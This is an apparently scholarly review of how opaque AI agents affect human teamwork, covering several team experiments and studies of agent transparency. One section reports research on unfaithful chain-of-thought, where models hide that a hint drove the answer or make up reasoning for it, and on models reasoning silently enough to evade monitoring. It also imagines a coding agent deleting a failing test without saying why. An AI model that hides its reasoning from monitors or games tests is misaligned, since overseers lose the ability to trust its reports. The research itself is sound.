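Fluent language also makes it harder to notice when an agent lacks competence. A human colleague who lacks the skill for a task will often hesitate or sound unsure. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that agents can produce confidence, warmth and apparent empathy independently of their competence. They also warn that an agent may give a plausible account of what a person wants without keeping a consistent model of it, or without revising that model when new evidence arrives. A person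 who hears such an account will naturally assume the agent has the understanding a human would need to give it.

People need to know an agent's limits before the work starts. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology organisation who had built systems of several cooperating language-model agents. One said that "the user doesn't know the limitations, the dos and the don'ts" of such a tool. Another said that products usually come with a list of what they can do, but very rarely with a list of what they can't. The study shows that people who build these systems recognise the problem, but 13 interviews at a single organisation can't show how widespread it is.

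METR's figures suggest that a list of an agent's limits will be hard to write. If two tasks of the same length in the same field can have opposite results, a description such as "good at programming tasks of up to two hours" does little to help someone decide whether to hand over a particular task. A record of past successes and failures on similar tasks would be more useful, if someone knows which similarities matter.

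### Adaptation

Such a record also goes out of date if the agent changes. Suppose a program has replaced Joost in Blocks World for Teams, and it always searches the rooms on the left first. Anna learns this and starts on the right. But the program has also been learning, and it switches to the right because Anna used to start on the left. They meet at the same door, and one of them gets the red bar. If both switch again, they will meet on the left. If only one of them adapted, they would quickly settle on different sides.

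This can happen even when nothing is hidden. From a recording of the last game, Anna would see exactly what the program did, but she would be misled about what it will do in the next one. More generally, making an agent more adaptable may make it less predictable, and people have less reason to adjust their habits to an agent whose habits may be different next week.

Mirsky and colleagues use the example of a personal assistant that manages someone's calendar and has to tell lasting preferences from temporary constraints. If its user turned down Friday meetings for two months because of a course, the assistant might infer a general dislike of Fridays and stop offering them. Each later schedule would look reasonable, and the user might not notice the mistaken inference for a long time.

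The user would need to know that the assistant had changed its behaviour, what it now assumed and on what evidence. Mirsky and colleagues propose that agents keep an explicit model of the person, separate from the language model, that records the evidence, uncertainty and history of each inference. The user could then find the entry about Fridays and correct it. The researchers call for tests of whether such models improve anticipation and recovery from misunderstandings over time.

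The claim that adaptation makes agents hard to follow rests more on reasoning like this than on measurements. Adaptation also has benefits. Human partners work together better as they adjust to each other, and Mirsky and colleagues want people and agents to learn from one another in the same way. An assistant that never learned about the course would be predictable but annoying. Adaptation is hard to follow mainly because it can happen without notice.

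### Long and fast work

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's figures for November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about one hour. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, it doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year.

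The 27-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it would take a human. METR explicitly rejects interpreting it as the time an agent works unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent working at five times human speed would finish a 27-hour task in less than five and a half hours.

The agent's speed makes it even harder for a teammate to keep up. Someone who checks on this agent once an hour has five hours' worth of skilled work to catch up on each time. With a human colleague, they would have one hour's worth, and probably a fair idea of how the colleague would spend it.

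People disagree about how well the figures describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the two companies. At a success rate of 80%, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says its tasks are cleaner than most real work and agents do worse on messier ones. If Naam is right, agents in real workplaces get stuck or go wrong much sooner than the benchmark suggests. People would then have shorter stretches of work to catch up on, but they would have to step in more often.

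An agent can log every command it runs and still be hard to follow, because its teammates have no time to read the log, even though it may contain everything they want to know. Systems with several agents produce more to read, and Naik and colleagues describe how difficult it is to trace which agent influenced which, or where an error started before other agents passed it on. One of their interviewees wanted logs that let both developers and users follow the agents' communication step by step. Another thought that developers need this much detail to find bugs, but that a summary is better for users.

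A teammate's only realistic option is usually to read the summary. It should cover at least how far the agent has got and which of its decisions affect other people's work. But somebody has to choose what goes into the summary, and when the work is long and fast, the agent itself is likely to do so.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Norman thought that the autopilots of the 1980s were not intelligent enough to comment on their own work as a first officer would. Language models can do this fluently. Many write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text the *chain of thought*. It is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer.

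One way to test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful is to add a hint to the question. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added an answer to the prompt, for instance by following a trigonometry problem with "the answer is 4". The models usually chose the answer in the hint, though without it they would often have chosen another. A faithful account would have mentioned the hint, but the paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a figure below 20% for models trained to reason, but also concludes from earlier studies that these models are more faithful than others.

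The written steps can also be wrong when the answer is right. Models sometimes make a mistake in the text and correct it without writing the correction down. A person checking the text would then find an error that had no effect on the result, and would learn little about how the model reached it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) also cites research in which Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where it made up a plausible line of reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

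A fluent but incomplete explanation can satisfy people who ought to keep asking, and Mirsky and colleagues note that it may make them more willing to accept a recommendation. With no explanation at all, a pilot would at least know that one was missing.

Written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 which found that the text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This would explain the poor results of the hint experiments. A model can copy an answer without working anything out, so the text may serve only to make the answer look justified. In a long calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results to use them later, as a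 person does with long division.

If a model's written reasoning stays faithful because the model needs it to solve the task, it matters a lot how much models can do without writing their reasoning down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this on 43 benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take humans about three minutes. The length of question that models could answer at this rate had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

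The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has since found a much larger jump in mathematics. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from pre-release tests of models. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had reached about six minutes. That is nearly three doublings, which would take almost three years at the pace Ward and colleagues measured. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different tasks.

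Forty minutes is still a small fraction of 27 hours, so an agent on a long task probably has to write down a good deal of its reasoning. But what a teammate most needs to know may be a small decision. A coding agent doesn't need a long calculation to decide to delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, and it could do so without writing down why. The log of its actions would still show the deletion, so its teammates would be wise to compare the agent's account of its work with a record it did not write.

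## What an opaque agent does to a team's work

People can safely ignore an agent whose actions don't affect them, so any harm from opacity should appear where people depend on the agent. That harm should grow as the agent makes more decisions that they cannot see. Johnson and colleagues tested this in 2012 with Blocks World for Teams, the game in which players who cannot see each other deliver coloured blocks in a set order.

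### More autonomy, less awareness

The experiment paired each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology with a software agent. The student moved one figure around the map and gave orders to the agent, which moved the other. Every student played once at each of four levels of autonomy.

1. The player directs every step, such as going to a room, entering it and picking up a block.
2. The agent combines some of these steps, so a single order takes it to a room and through the door.
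3. The player names a colour, and the agent decides where to look for it. It always goes to the nearest room it has not searched.
4. The player tells the agent to achieve the goal, and the agent does everything else, including choosing which colour to fetch.

The agent never made a mistake and remembered everything it had seen. It searched the way most human players do, which should have made it easy to predict. Johnson and colleagues made the agent this reliable to rule out the explanation that players did badly because they trusted an incompetent partner. They also left out nearly everything that would have helped the player and the agent coordinate. The agent reported only that it had finished a task the player had given it. They admit that this may seem extreme in such a simple game, but argue that equally opaque systems are common.

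As autonomy rose, the players found the agent less demanding to work with, and they also felt less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both trends were far too strong to be chance. (The test statistics were 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for awareness, and anything above 7.8 counts as significant.)

At level 4, the human and the agent got in each other's way. They sometimes held blocks of the same colour at the same time, which was always wasteful because the team needed each colour only once. This hardly happened at the other levels. The agent also blocked the human from entering rooms far more often than at any other level. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment by dropping them in the hall or delivering them in the wrong order, including five at level 4 and three at level 1. Johnson and colleagues blame the losses at level 1 on the workload. They blame those at level 4 on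 opacity, since players ranked that level as the least demanding.

Most players (63%) said the level 3 team had performed best, while 17% chose level 4. Players also most wanted to play level 3 again. Their reasons included "predictable" and "automatic, but still have control".

The effect on speed is much less clear. Average completion times improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from one run to the next, while a mistake such as a redundant trip added perhaps 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues point out that level 4 was not the fastest for 83% of the players, but the expected figure would be 75% if all four levels were equally fast, a difference of only two people among the 24 players.

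The lost blocks are also weak evidence, because if the ten losses had fallen at random across the levels, level 4 would have had at least five of them about 8% of the time. The results on collisions and duplicated work are stronger.

A busier agent did not help either. It spent much less time waiting for orders at level 4 than at level 1, but the teams entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks at every level. The two players also collided most at level 4, so idle time would have been a poor way to judge the agent.

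### Why the players collided

The experiment varied how much the agent decided, not how much of it the players could see. From level 3 to level 4, the player lost both sight of which colour the agent was going for and the power to choose it. At the first three levels, one person chose the colours for both figures, so the figures could end up with the same colour only if that person made a mistake. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge this. Two people playing with the chat switched off would probably also pick up the same colour now and then.

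To separate opacity from autonomy, an experimenter would need a second version of level 4, in which the agent makes the same decisions but announces them. If the collisions disappeared, opacity would be to blame. The 2012 experiment had no such version, so it cannot show that transparency would have restored the team's performance. (In a separate study, Harbers and colleagues tested agents that explain themselves in the same game.)

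The agent also lacked information about the player. Johnson and colleagues note in a later account that the agent at level 3 had to choose rooms without the information a person would have had. At level 4 it presumably had no information about which colour the player was already carrying. Providing that information would have prevented some of the duplicated work without making the agent any more visible, so a collision between a person and an agent is not by itself evidence that the person needed to see more.

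The measure of opacity also has a weakness. Players ranked the four levels from most to least aware in a survey at the end of the session, but a ranking does not show how much awareness they lost or whether they really knew less. Someone who has just directed every step of an agent's work will feel well informed about it. It would be more convincing to stop the game at random moments and ask players where the agent is and what it is carrying.

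Even so, the result suggests that giving a competent agent more autonomy does not always help. This agent was faultless, yet most players thought their team did better when they made some of its decisions for it.

### Who volunteers information and who has to ask

Unlike the agent in Blocks World, one built by the US Air Force Research Laboratory could hold a limited conversation. Researchers in Arizona tested it as the pilot of a simulated drone. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a team of three that has to photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target. The pilot and the photographer then agree on a height and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good. They communicate only by text, and the drone keeps flying while they type, so a correct message that arrives late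 may be useless.

In the main experiment, 30 teams each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. In ten teams, the pilot was the program, a model of human thinking with a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Another ten had a novice human pilot. In the last ten, an experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for requesting information and passing it on at the right moments.

| Average | Program as pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
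|---|---|---|---|
| Team score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The program's teams scored about as well as the novices' teams (the difference was not significant, p = 0.18). But they took longer to get a good picture after reaching a target, which is the part of the task that depends most on timely messages. Only the teams with an expert pilot improved over the missions, while the program's teams got worse.

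Members of a team that works well gradually need to ask each other less, because they learn what the others need and say it unprompted. With a novice pilot, questions about one another's status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the last, and with an expert they fell from 17.9 to 12.7. With the program, they stayed between five and six. Cooke and colleagues interpret this lack of decline as a sign of immature coordination, in which team members ask for information more than they volunteer it.

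The figures fit only part of that description. The program's teams did exchange the fewest updates, and they repeated requests most often. But they also asked the fewest questions about status, even in the last mission, so they seem to have communicated less in both directions. This may be because the program was hard to talk to. The researchers had to give people a template for their messages because the program could not handle the full range of ordinary language.

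The program's skill as a pilot helped little when it worked with people. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it had scored 889 on average, well above the novices, but with human teammates it scored 608. Some of this drop came from malfunctions. In four missions, the program stopped interacting with its teammates even though they had sent well-structured messages on time, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores statistically. Its scores also varied about three times as much as the novices' did.

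The expert volunteered information, asked for it, and was also the best pilot, so it is unclear from the experiment how much each contributed to the expert's lead. The experiment also did not include a program that flew as this one did but kept its teammates better informed.

The teams differed more clearly in how they handled unexpected events. During the missions, the researchers introduced obstacles such as a new target, and the expert's teams had about four times the novices' teams' odds of overcoming them. The program's teams overcame fewer than the novices' teams, but not significantly fewer. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on the drone research, reports that teams with an artificial member score significantly lower on awareness of such events, and attributes this to the agents' failure to anticipate what others need. The 2016 figures support that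 conclusion when the program is compared with an expert who anticipates those needs, but not when it is compared with a beginner.

### The effect of the label

People might also treat a program differently simply because they know it is one. The same researchers had tested this in an earlier experiment with 20 teams. Every team worked with a human pilot in another room, but the researchers told half of the teams that the pilot was a program. The two groups scored almost the same, 256 for the teams told this and 259 for the others. The teams told that the pilot was a program liked the pilot better. They also made more suggestions (696 against 511), which Cooke and colleagues interpret as a need to control the machine, but this difference was not significant.

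The deception may not have worked very well. When the researchers asked people afterwards whether they had at any time suspected that the pilot was human, 90% said yes. The question was leading, though, so it is unclear how many had really suspected it.

*Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* found that people who believed their third teammate was artificial performed worse than those who believed it was human, except on the hardest task, where they performed better. Their mental models were no less similar. Poor results with a real agent may therefore come partly from what people expect of machines, and a study that compares an agent with a human partner cannot separate the effect of these expectations from that of opacity unless it controls for whether people believe their partner is artificial.

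Adding an agent does not always lower a team's score. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* compared different mixtures of people and AI in a simulated emergency, and the mixed teams outperformed the all-human teams. How well members thought they understood one another did not predict how well they performed. An agent that is good enough at the task can presumably make up for a lot of poor coordination, especially when the work is easy to divide.

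### A good partner that people dislike

In the card game Hanabi, the partners can hardly divide the work. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees their partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build five coloured piles, each numbered from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are scarce, so players infer more from them than they literally state. If your partner uses one to point out a single red card, they probably want you to play it.

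Programs that learn to play Hanabi often train with copies of themselves and develop conventions that nobody else knows. One earlier program listed in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) averaged 24.0 points with a copy of itself and 9.2 with people. Weaker play by people cannot explain the whole drop, because pairs of people on an online platform average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). The comparison is rough because the studies had different conditions, but it suggests that a program that plays almost perfectly with copies of itself may still be a worse partner than an ordinary person if you and the program cannot understand each other's hints.

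Siu and colleagues tested a newer program called Other-Play, whose training discourages private conventions. They expected people to prefer it to SmartBot, a program that follows fixed rules, and to do better with it. Each of 29 people played three games with each program without knowing which was which.

The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, found it more reliable and thought it understood them better. Only their ratings of mental workload did not clearly favor either agent. One participant scored 70 points in three games with Other-Play and only 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed.

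Experienced players rated SmartBot about the same as novices did, but they gave Other-Play much lower marks for teamwork and for how well they understood its intentions. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes much of their knowledge of those situations useless. If so, the people who have the most to contribute may also lose the most from working with such a partner. In the drone experiment too, people's knowledge of how to work with a partner was less useful when the partner did not respond as a person would.

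Some players gave up on Other-Play. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away", and saw no point in continuing to help. Siu and colleagues found that low workload with Other-Play often reflected this kind of frustration. A low workload rating can therefore be a bad sign, because working with a partner takes less effort once you stop trying to understand it.

Scores did not differ significantly between the two programs, although a team whose members have stopped exchanging hints should eventually score badly. The experiment may have been too small and short to detect an effect. A player's total with one program differed from their total with the other by as much as 57 points, and the starting deck, which the experimenters did not control, affects how many points are possible. With only 29 players, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the programs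 were equally good partners. The programs also differed in much more than how easy they were to follow, so the preference for SmartBot does not measure the effect of opacity alone.

People don't dislike partners simply for having learned to play instead of following rules. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 241 people, larger than the 2021 one, in which some of the best-rated partners had learned the game through off-belief learning, a method designed to keep programs from relying on private conventions. Moves that looked irrational lowered people's ratings, while the team's score predicted the ratings only weakly. People in the 2021 study apparently objected to the way Other-Play played.

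### An agent in the team chat

The participants in these experiments worked with an agent for a few hours at most, usually alongside strangers, and could not simply leave. Colleagues in an office can mute an agent, avoid it or start another chat without it. Qadri and colleagues studied such a case at Google, where developers placed an agent called Team Agent in the chats and documents of more than 20 teams, and it gave more than 11,000 responses over five months. It could answer questions when asked, but it also acted unprompted by filing bug reports, commenting on documents, and reacting to messages with text or emoji.

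On a team like this, someone who is stuck posts a message in the chat and waits for a colleague to notice. One of the 17 people interviewed said that after the agent began responding to these messages, "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it". But only the agent had responded, and its response didn't help. The participant called this a "bystander effect", the term psychologists use for people's tendency to help less when others are present.

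This is an unusual failure of backup. The colleagues had noticed the problem, and everyone could see the agent's reaction. They drew a conclusion from that reaction that would often be right about a person. Another interviewee explained that people at the company use emoji to show that they are paying attention or have dealt with something, and that the agent's emoji were confusing because nobody knew what they meant. The agent's reaction made the state of the work harder to see, so the team would have been better off if the agent had stayed silent or said plainly whether it was working on the problem.

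Information exchange suffered in other ways. The agent often treated old notes as current and mistook differences between versions of a document for errors. One morning, several developers arrived to find a string of comments telling them to fix things that were not wrong, and they lost time checking them. In another team, the agent tagged a vice president in 16 separate bug reports. Someone on that team asked it to respond less often, and it agreed, but the person had no idea what had changed in its memory. When people can't see whether an instruction has had any effect, they can't easily rely on it and have to keep watching the agent. Another participant reported having to "watch its every action".

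Some people moved conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats that the agent could not read, and one suspected that the team was using its main chat less. People moved these conversations mainly because they felt watched or feared that the agent would repeat something private, so opacity is at most part of the reason. Colleagues can still hear less from one another as a result.

The agent was also useful. When a technical lead asked it for a design document, it found one that a colleague had posted a month earlier and everyone had lost track of. The lead approved the design. In another team, it found a fault in a way that one participant said no human would have tried. These successes came from the same readiness to act unprompted that caused the trouble, so making the agent more passive would also make it less useful.

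The study does not show how common any of this was. Qadri and colleagues deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent, and eight of the 17 had used it for a month or less. All of them worked for one company where people are keen to try new AI. The agent's developers are among the study's authors, although they did not conduct the interviews or see the full transcripts. Most importantly, the results are what people said, and the bystander effect is a single participant's account. Nobody measured whether colleagues answered less often after the agent arrived. Researchers could check this in the chat logs by comparing how long a request waits for its first human reply when the agent has reacted to it and when it has not.

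## What agents can tell their teammates, and whether it helps

Some of the trouble in Google's team chat arose because nobody could interpret an agent's signals. For more than ten years, researchers have studied what agents should communicate instead and tested whether people do better with that information. Step 5 of the argument, which recommends transparency, depends on their results.

### Three levels of information

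*Situation awareness* is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In Endsley's 1995 theory, it consists of perceiving what matters, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A fighter pilot who sees three enemy aircraft has to work out from their positions what they are trying to do, and then whether they are likely to attack.

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues used this theory to list what an agent should display so that people can have the same kind of awareness of the agent. They called the result the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) describes its three levels. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals, plans and actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 is what it expects to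 happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

A program that has replaced Joost in Blocks World for Teams could send Anna these messages:

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and actions | "I'm in the hall with no block, and I'm going to room B3 to fetch the blue one." |
| 2 | Reasoning | "I chose B3 because it's the nearest room where I've seen a blue block, and you said you would deliver the red one." |
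| 3 | Predicted outcomes and uncertainty | "I expect to reach the drop zone in 40 seconds. I saw the block three minutes ago, so it may be gone, and then I'll need at least another minute." |

From the level 1 message, Anna knows not to fetch a blue block herself. With the level 2 message, she can correct the program if she has lost the red block. With the level 3 message, if the blue block is not in the drop zone after a minute, she knows that something has gone wrong and has a good idea what.

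In Endsley's theory the levels build on one another, but an agent can display any level of the SAT model without the others. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that someone in a hurry might need only the agent's proposed action and its predicted outcome. Nobody had tested this suggestion when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the early experiments in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*.

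Bhaskara also describes a 2013 account by Joseph Lyons, who wanted robots to communicate their purpose, their current task, how they make decisions and how they sense their surroundings. He also wanted them to say what they believe about the person, such as who is responsible for which task and whether the person seems tired. In Blocks World, the program might tell Anna, "I think you're searching the rooms on the left", and she could correct it if it was wrong.

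In 2018, Chen and colleagues extended their model in a similar way, so that the person also shares goals, reasoning and predictions with the agent, and each keeps the other informed about its part of the shared work. The fully autonomous agent in Johnson and colleagues' game could have benefited from such information, since it presumably did not know what its human partner was carrying. People could have provided it through a chat box, but in 2018 that would have required either extensive training for users or an agent that was good at reading ordinary language. Language models have since made such agents possible.

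Designers still use the three levels. In *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration*, Li, Chiossi and colleagues (2025) combine a similar set with choices about when and how an agent should communicate. They also warn that displaying information does not guarantee that anyone becomes aware of it.

### When people can accept or reject advice

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people command several unmanned vehicles with an agent's help. For each mission, the agent proposed two plans and recommended one. In three of the eight missions, its recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

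Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the agent showed only the basic plan. At the middle level, it added its reasoning, such as how the vehicles' speed and capabilities affected its choice. At the highest level, it also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect speed. The first two rows of the table come from Bhaskara's account of the results, and the third follows from them.

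| | Basic plan | Reasoning added | Uncertainty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected a wrong recommendation | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Right decisions in eight missions | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right five times out of eight, and people who saw only the basic plan did little better. The agent's reasoning helped people with both good and bad recommendations, while the information about uncertainty helped almost entirely with the bad ones.

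A likely reason is that people can compare an agent's reasoning with what they know. Suppose the agent recommends a boat because it is fast, but the commander has just asked for a quiet approach. The stated reason shows that the agent has not taken the request into account, which the recommendation alone would not show.

Kimberly Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different display and separated the agent's predictions from its uncertainty. According to Chen and colleagues, people again performed best when the agent showed everything, but this time they took longer to decide.

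But more information does not always help. In an experiment by Julia Wright and colleagues, people guided a convoy through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from command. An agent called RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route, and it was not always right. One group saw only "Change to convoy path recommended". A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

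The researchers studied complacency, the tendency to accept an agent's advice without checking it. Participants who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. But those who also saw the age of the report did no better than those who saw no reason.

This may have more to do with ambiguity than with the amount of information. After an hour the fog may have lifted or thickened, so the report's age is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that less ambiguous information might have had a different effect. The experiment therefore does not show that people can cope with only one reason at a time.

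In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues gave everyone information about both the original and proposed routes. RoboLeader's reasons then no longer helped people overall. They seemed to worsen the decisions of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency and had little effect on others.

Predictions can also fail to help. In an earlier experiment by Wright and colleagues, people planned routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. Bhaskara reports that participants used less fuel when the display included reasoning, but when it also included predictions of how each route would affect the team's resources, they used more fuel than with the reasoning alone. Battery use did not differ in the same way.

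Rajabiyazdi tested a machine-learning system that helped 24 people make maintenance decisions, and found no evidence that giving a rationale for its output made the system more effective or improved how people relied on it. In all these experiments, one party recommends or displays something and the other decides, so the results are a limited guide to closer teamwork.

### When people work alongside an agent

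Anthony Selkowitz and colleagues studied a robot that carried supplies for a simulated infantry squad. Participants monitored its display while they watched for threats. When the robot reached an obstacle, the experimenters paused the simulation and asked participants what the robot was doing, why, and what would happen to its resources. Johnson and colleagues' experiment had no test of this kind.

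Participants gave better answers about the robot's reasons and its future when the display included all three levels than when it included only the first two. The effects were modest, and the display accounted for about 6% of the variance in answers about reasons. Adding information about uncertainty did not improve the answers further.

Showing people the robot's reasons without its predictions did not improve their answers about those reasons, although level 2 of the SAT model is meant to help people understand them. People may have understood the robot's choice only when they also saw the gain it predicted. The participants could not redirect the robot, so the experiment could not show whether better-informed people would have been better teammates.

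Harbers and colleagues tested an agent as a teammate in Blocks World for Teams. Sixteen people each played one game with an agent that explained its actions and another with an agent that did not. Both agents reported what they saw and did, with messages such as "I'm going to room C1". The explaining agent also gave its purpose, as in "I am going to Room B3 to search for an orange block". Its messages were longer, but it did not send more of them.

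Teams took 596 seconds on average with explanations and 593 without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.95). The experiment could also easily have missed a gain of half a minute, about the time lost to a redundant trip in this game, because it had only 16 participants and times typically differed from the average by about 100 seconds. Harbers and colleagues, however, thought that more participants would probably not have changed the result, because the averages were so close.

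The explanations did affect how people felt. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well they knew what the agent was doing at 6.1 with explanations and 5.1 without (p = 0.03). Fifteen of the 16 thought the explaining agent provided just enough information, while ten thought the other one provided too little. Three other ratings of understanding hardly differed, including how well people understood the agent's reasons (5.9 and 5.7), and one significant result out of four is rather weak evidence.

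In the SAT model, the purpose of an action belongs to level 1. The agent never explained why it chose one room over another, so the experiment compared two versions of level 1 information and did not test the effect of sharing the agent's reasoning. Harbers and colleagues suggest that information about the agent's strategy might have been more useful.

In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That, Dave*, Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022) tested explanations from agents that could ask a teammate to take over a task, and could accept or refuse such requests. Without an explanation, a refusal is hard to interpret, because the agent may lack the skill, be too busy or be too far away. If the agent gives its reason, its teammate knows whether it is worth asking again later.

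The researchers analysed data from 36 people, each of whom played two simulated tasks with two agents. In one task the team repaired damage on a ship, and in the other it searched for victims in collapsed buildings. Each person worked with explaining agents in one task and silent agents in the other. Afterwards, they had to predict whether an agent would make, accept or refuse a request in a new situation. They scored 0.74 out of 1 after working with explaining agents and 0.59 after working with silent ones. They also gave 7.67 valid reasons per person for making or receiving requests after working with explaining agents, compared with 4.67 after working with silent ones.

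The explanations seem to have helped people understand how the agents made decisions. They did not significantly improve people's knowledge of which agent was best at a task, or which task was best for an agent. The agents' skills differed greatly and never changed, so people may have learned about them just by watching.

Schadd and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not improve team performance, but they support this only with ratings, in which people found the collaboration about equally fluent with or without explanations. They do not report whether teams with explaining agents finished faster, so the paper is weaker evidence about performance than its conclusion suggests.

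A separate test used teams made up entirely of software agents. Five agents that knew one another's skills exactly and could exchange tasks finished an easy ship search in 46% less time than agents that kept to their assigned tasks, and a difficult one in 43% less. This shows how valuable accurate models of teammates can be, at least in this task, though much of the gain may come from the freedom to exchange tasks, which the other agents lacked.

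The agents in these experiments shared information about themselves, but *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested the other half of Lyons's account, in which an agent shows what it believes about the person. In its game, the player walks to one of several work stations, and an agent has to guess which one and bring the right tool. Some players could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, others had to click a button to see them, and the rest never saw them.

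The analysis included 279 people, many more than in the Blocks World experiments. The number of steps was almost the same in all three groups (p = 0.965), and so was the time (p = 0.928). Satisfaction and workload did not differ significantly either.

Amitai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sharing the agent's beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration. They base this on written answers, which ChatGPT sorted into themes and the first author checked. Of the players without the display, 36% expressed confusion about the agent, while 49% of those who always saw it described deliberately trying to influence the agent. These answers suggest that people thought about the game differently. But 45% of the players with the button still complained about inefficiency or a lack of response, and the satisfaction questionnaire showed no clear gain, so the evidence for a better experience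 is weak.

### Plans written by language models

The agents in these team experiments followed fairly simple rules. Language models can write out a plan for almost any everyday task, which makes it easy to show people what an agent intends to do. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used a language-model agent for six simulated tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step.

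A study by He and colleagues varied how much people took part in an agent's planning and execution. People who took part could improve the results by correcting faulty plans and fixing errors as the agent worked. But taking part did not make them better at judging when to trust the agent. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

Taking part also required a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, people made the plan worse by changing it. The gains therefore depended on the task and on whether the plan needed fixing.

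The experiment varied both what people saw and what they could do, so it does not isolate the effect of a readable plan. It does show that a readable plan can mislead people about whether it will work. This problem is different from unfaithful reasoning, because an agent can follow a bad plan exactly as stated. Agents have become much more capable since the study, so they may produce fewer bad plans, but the faults in their plans may also be harder to spot.

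### Effects on understanding, trust, workload, speed and performance

A display can improve one of these without improving the others. The table shows the main effects of giving people more information. A dash means that a result is missing or that the study did not measure it.

| Study | Understanding | Trust | Workload | Time | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | – | Higher | No change | No change | Better |
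| Stowers and colleagues | – | Higher | No change | Slower decisions | Better |
| Wright and colleagues (RoboLeader, first experiment) | – | Mixed | No change | No change | Better with a reason, but not with its age as well |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Better | Higher | No change | – | – |
| Harbers and colleagues | One of four ratings higher | – | – | No change | No change |
| Schadd and colleagues | Better predictions | – | Unclear | – | No change in ratings |
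| Amitai and colleagues | – | – | No change | No change | No change |

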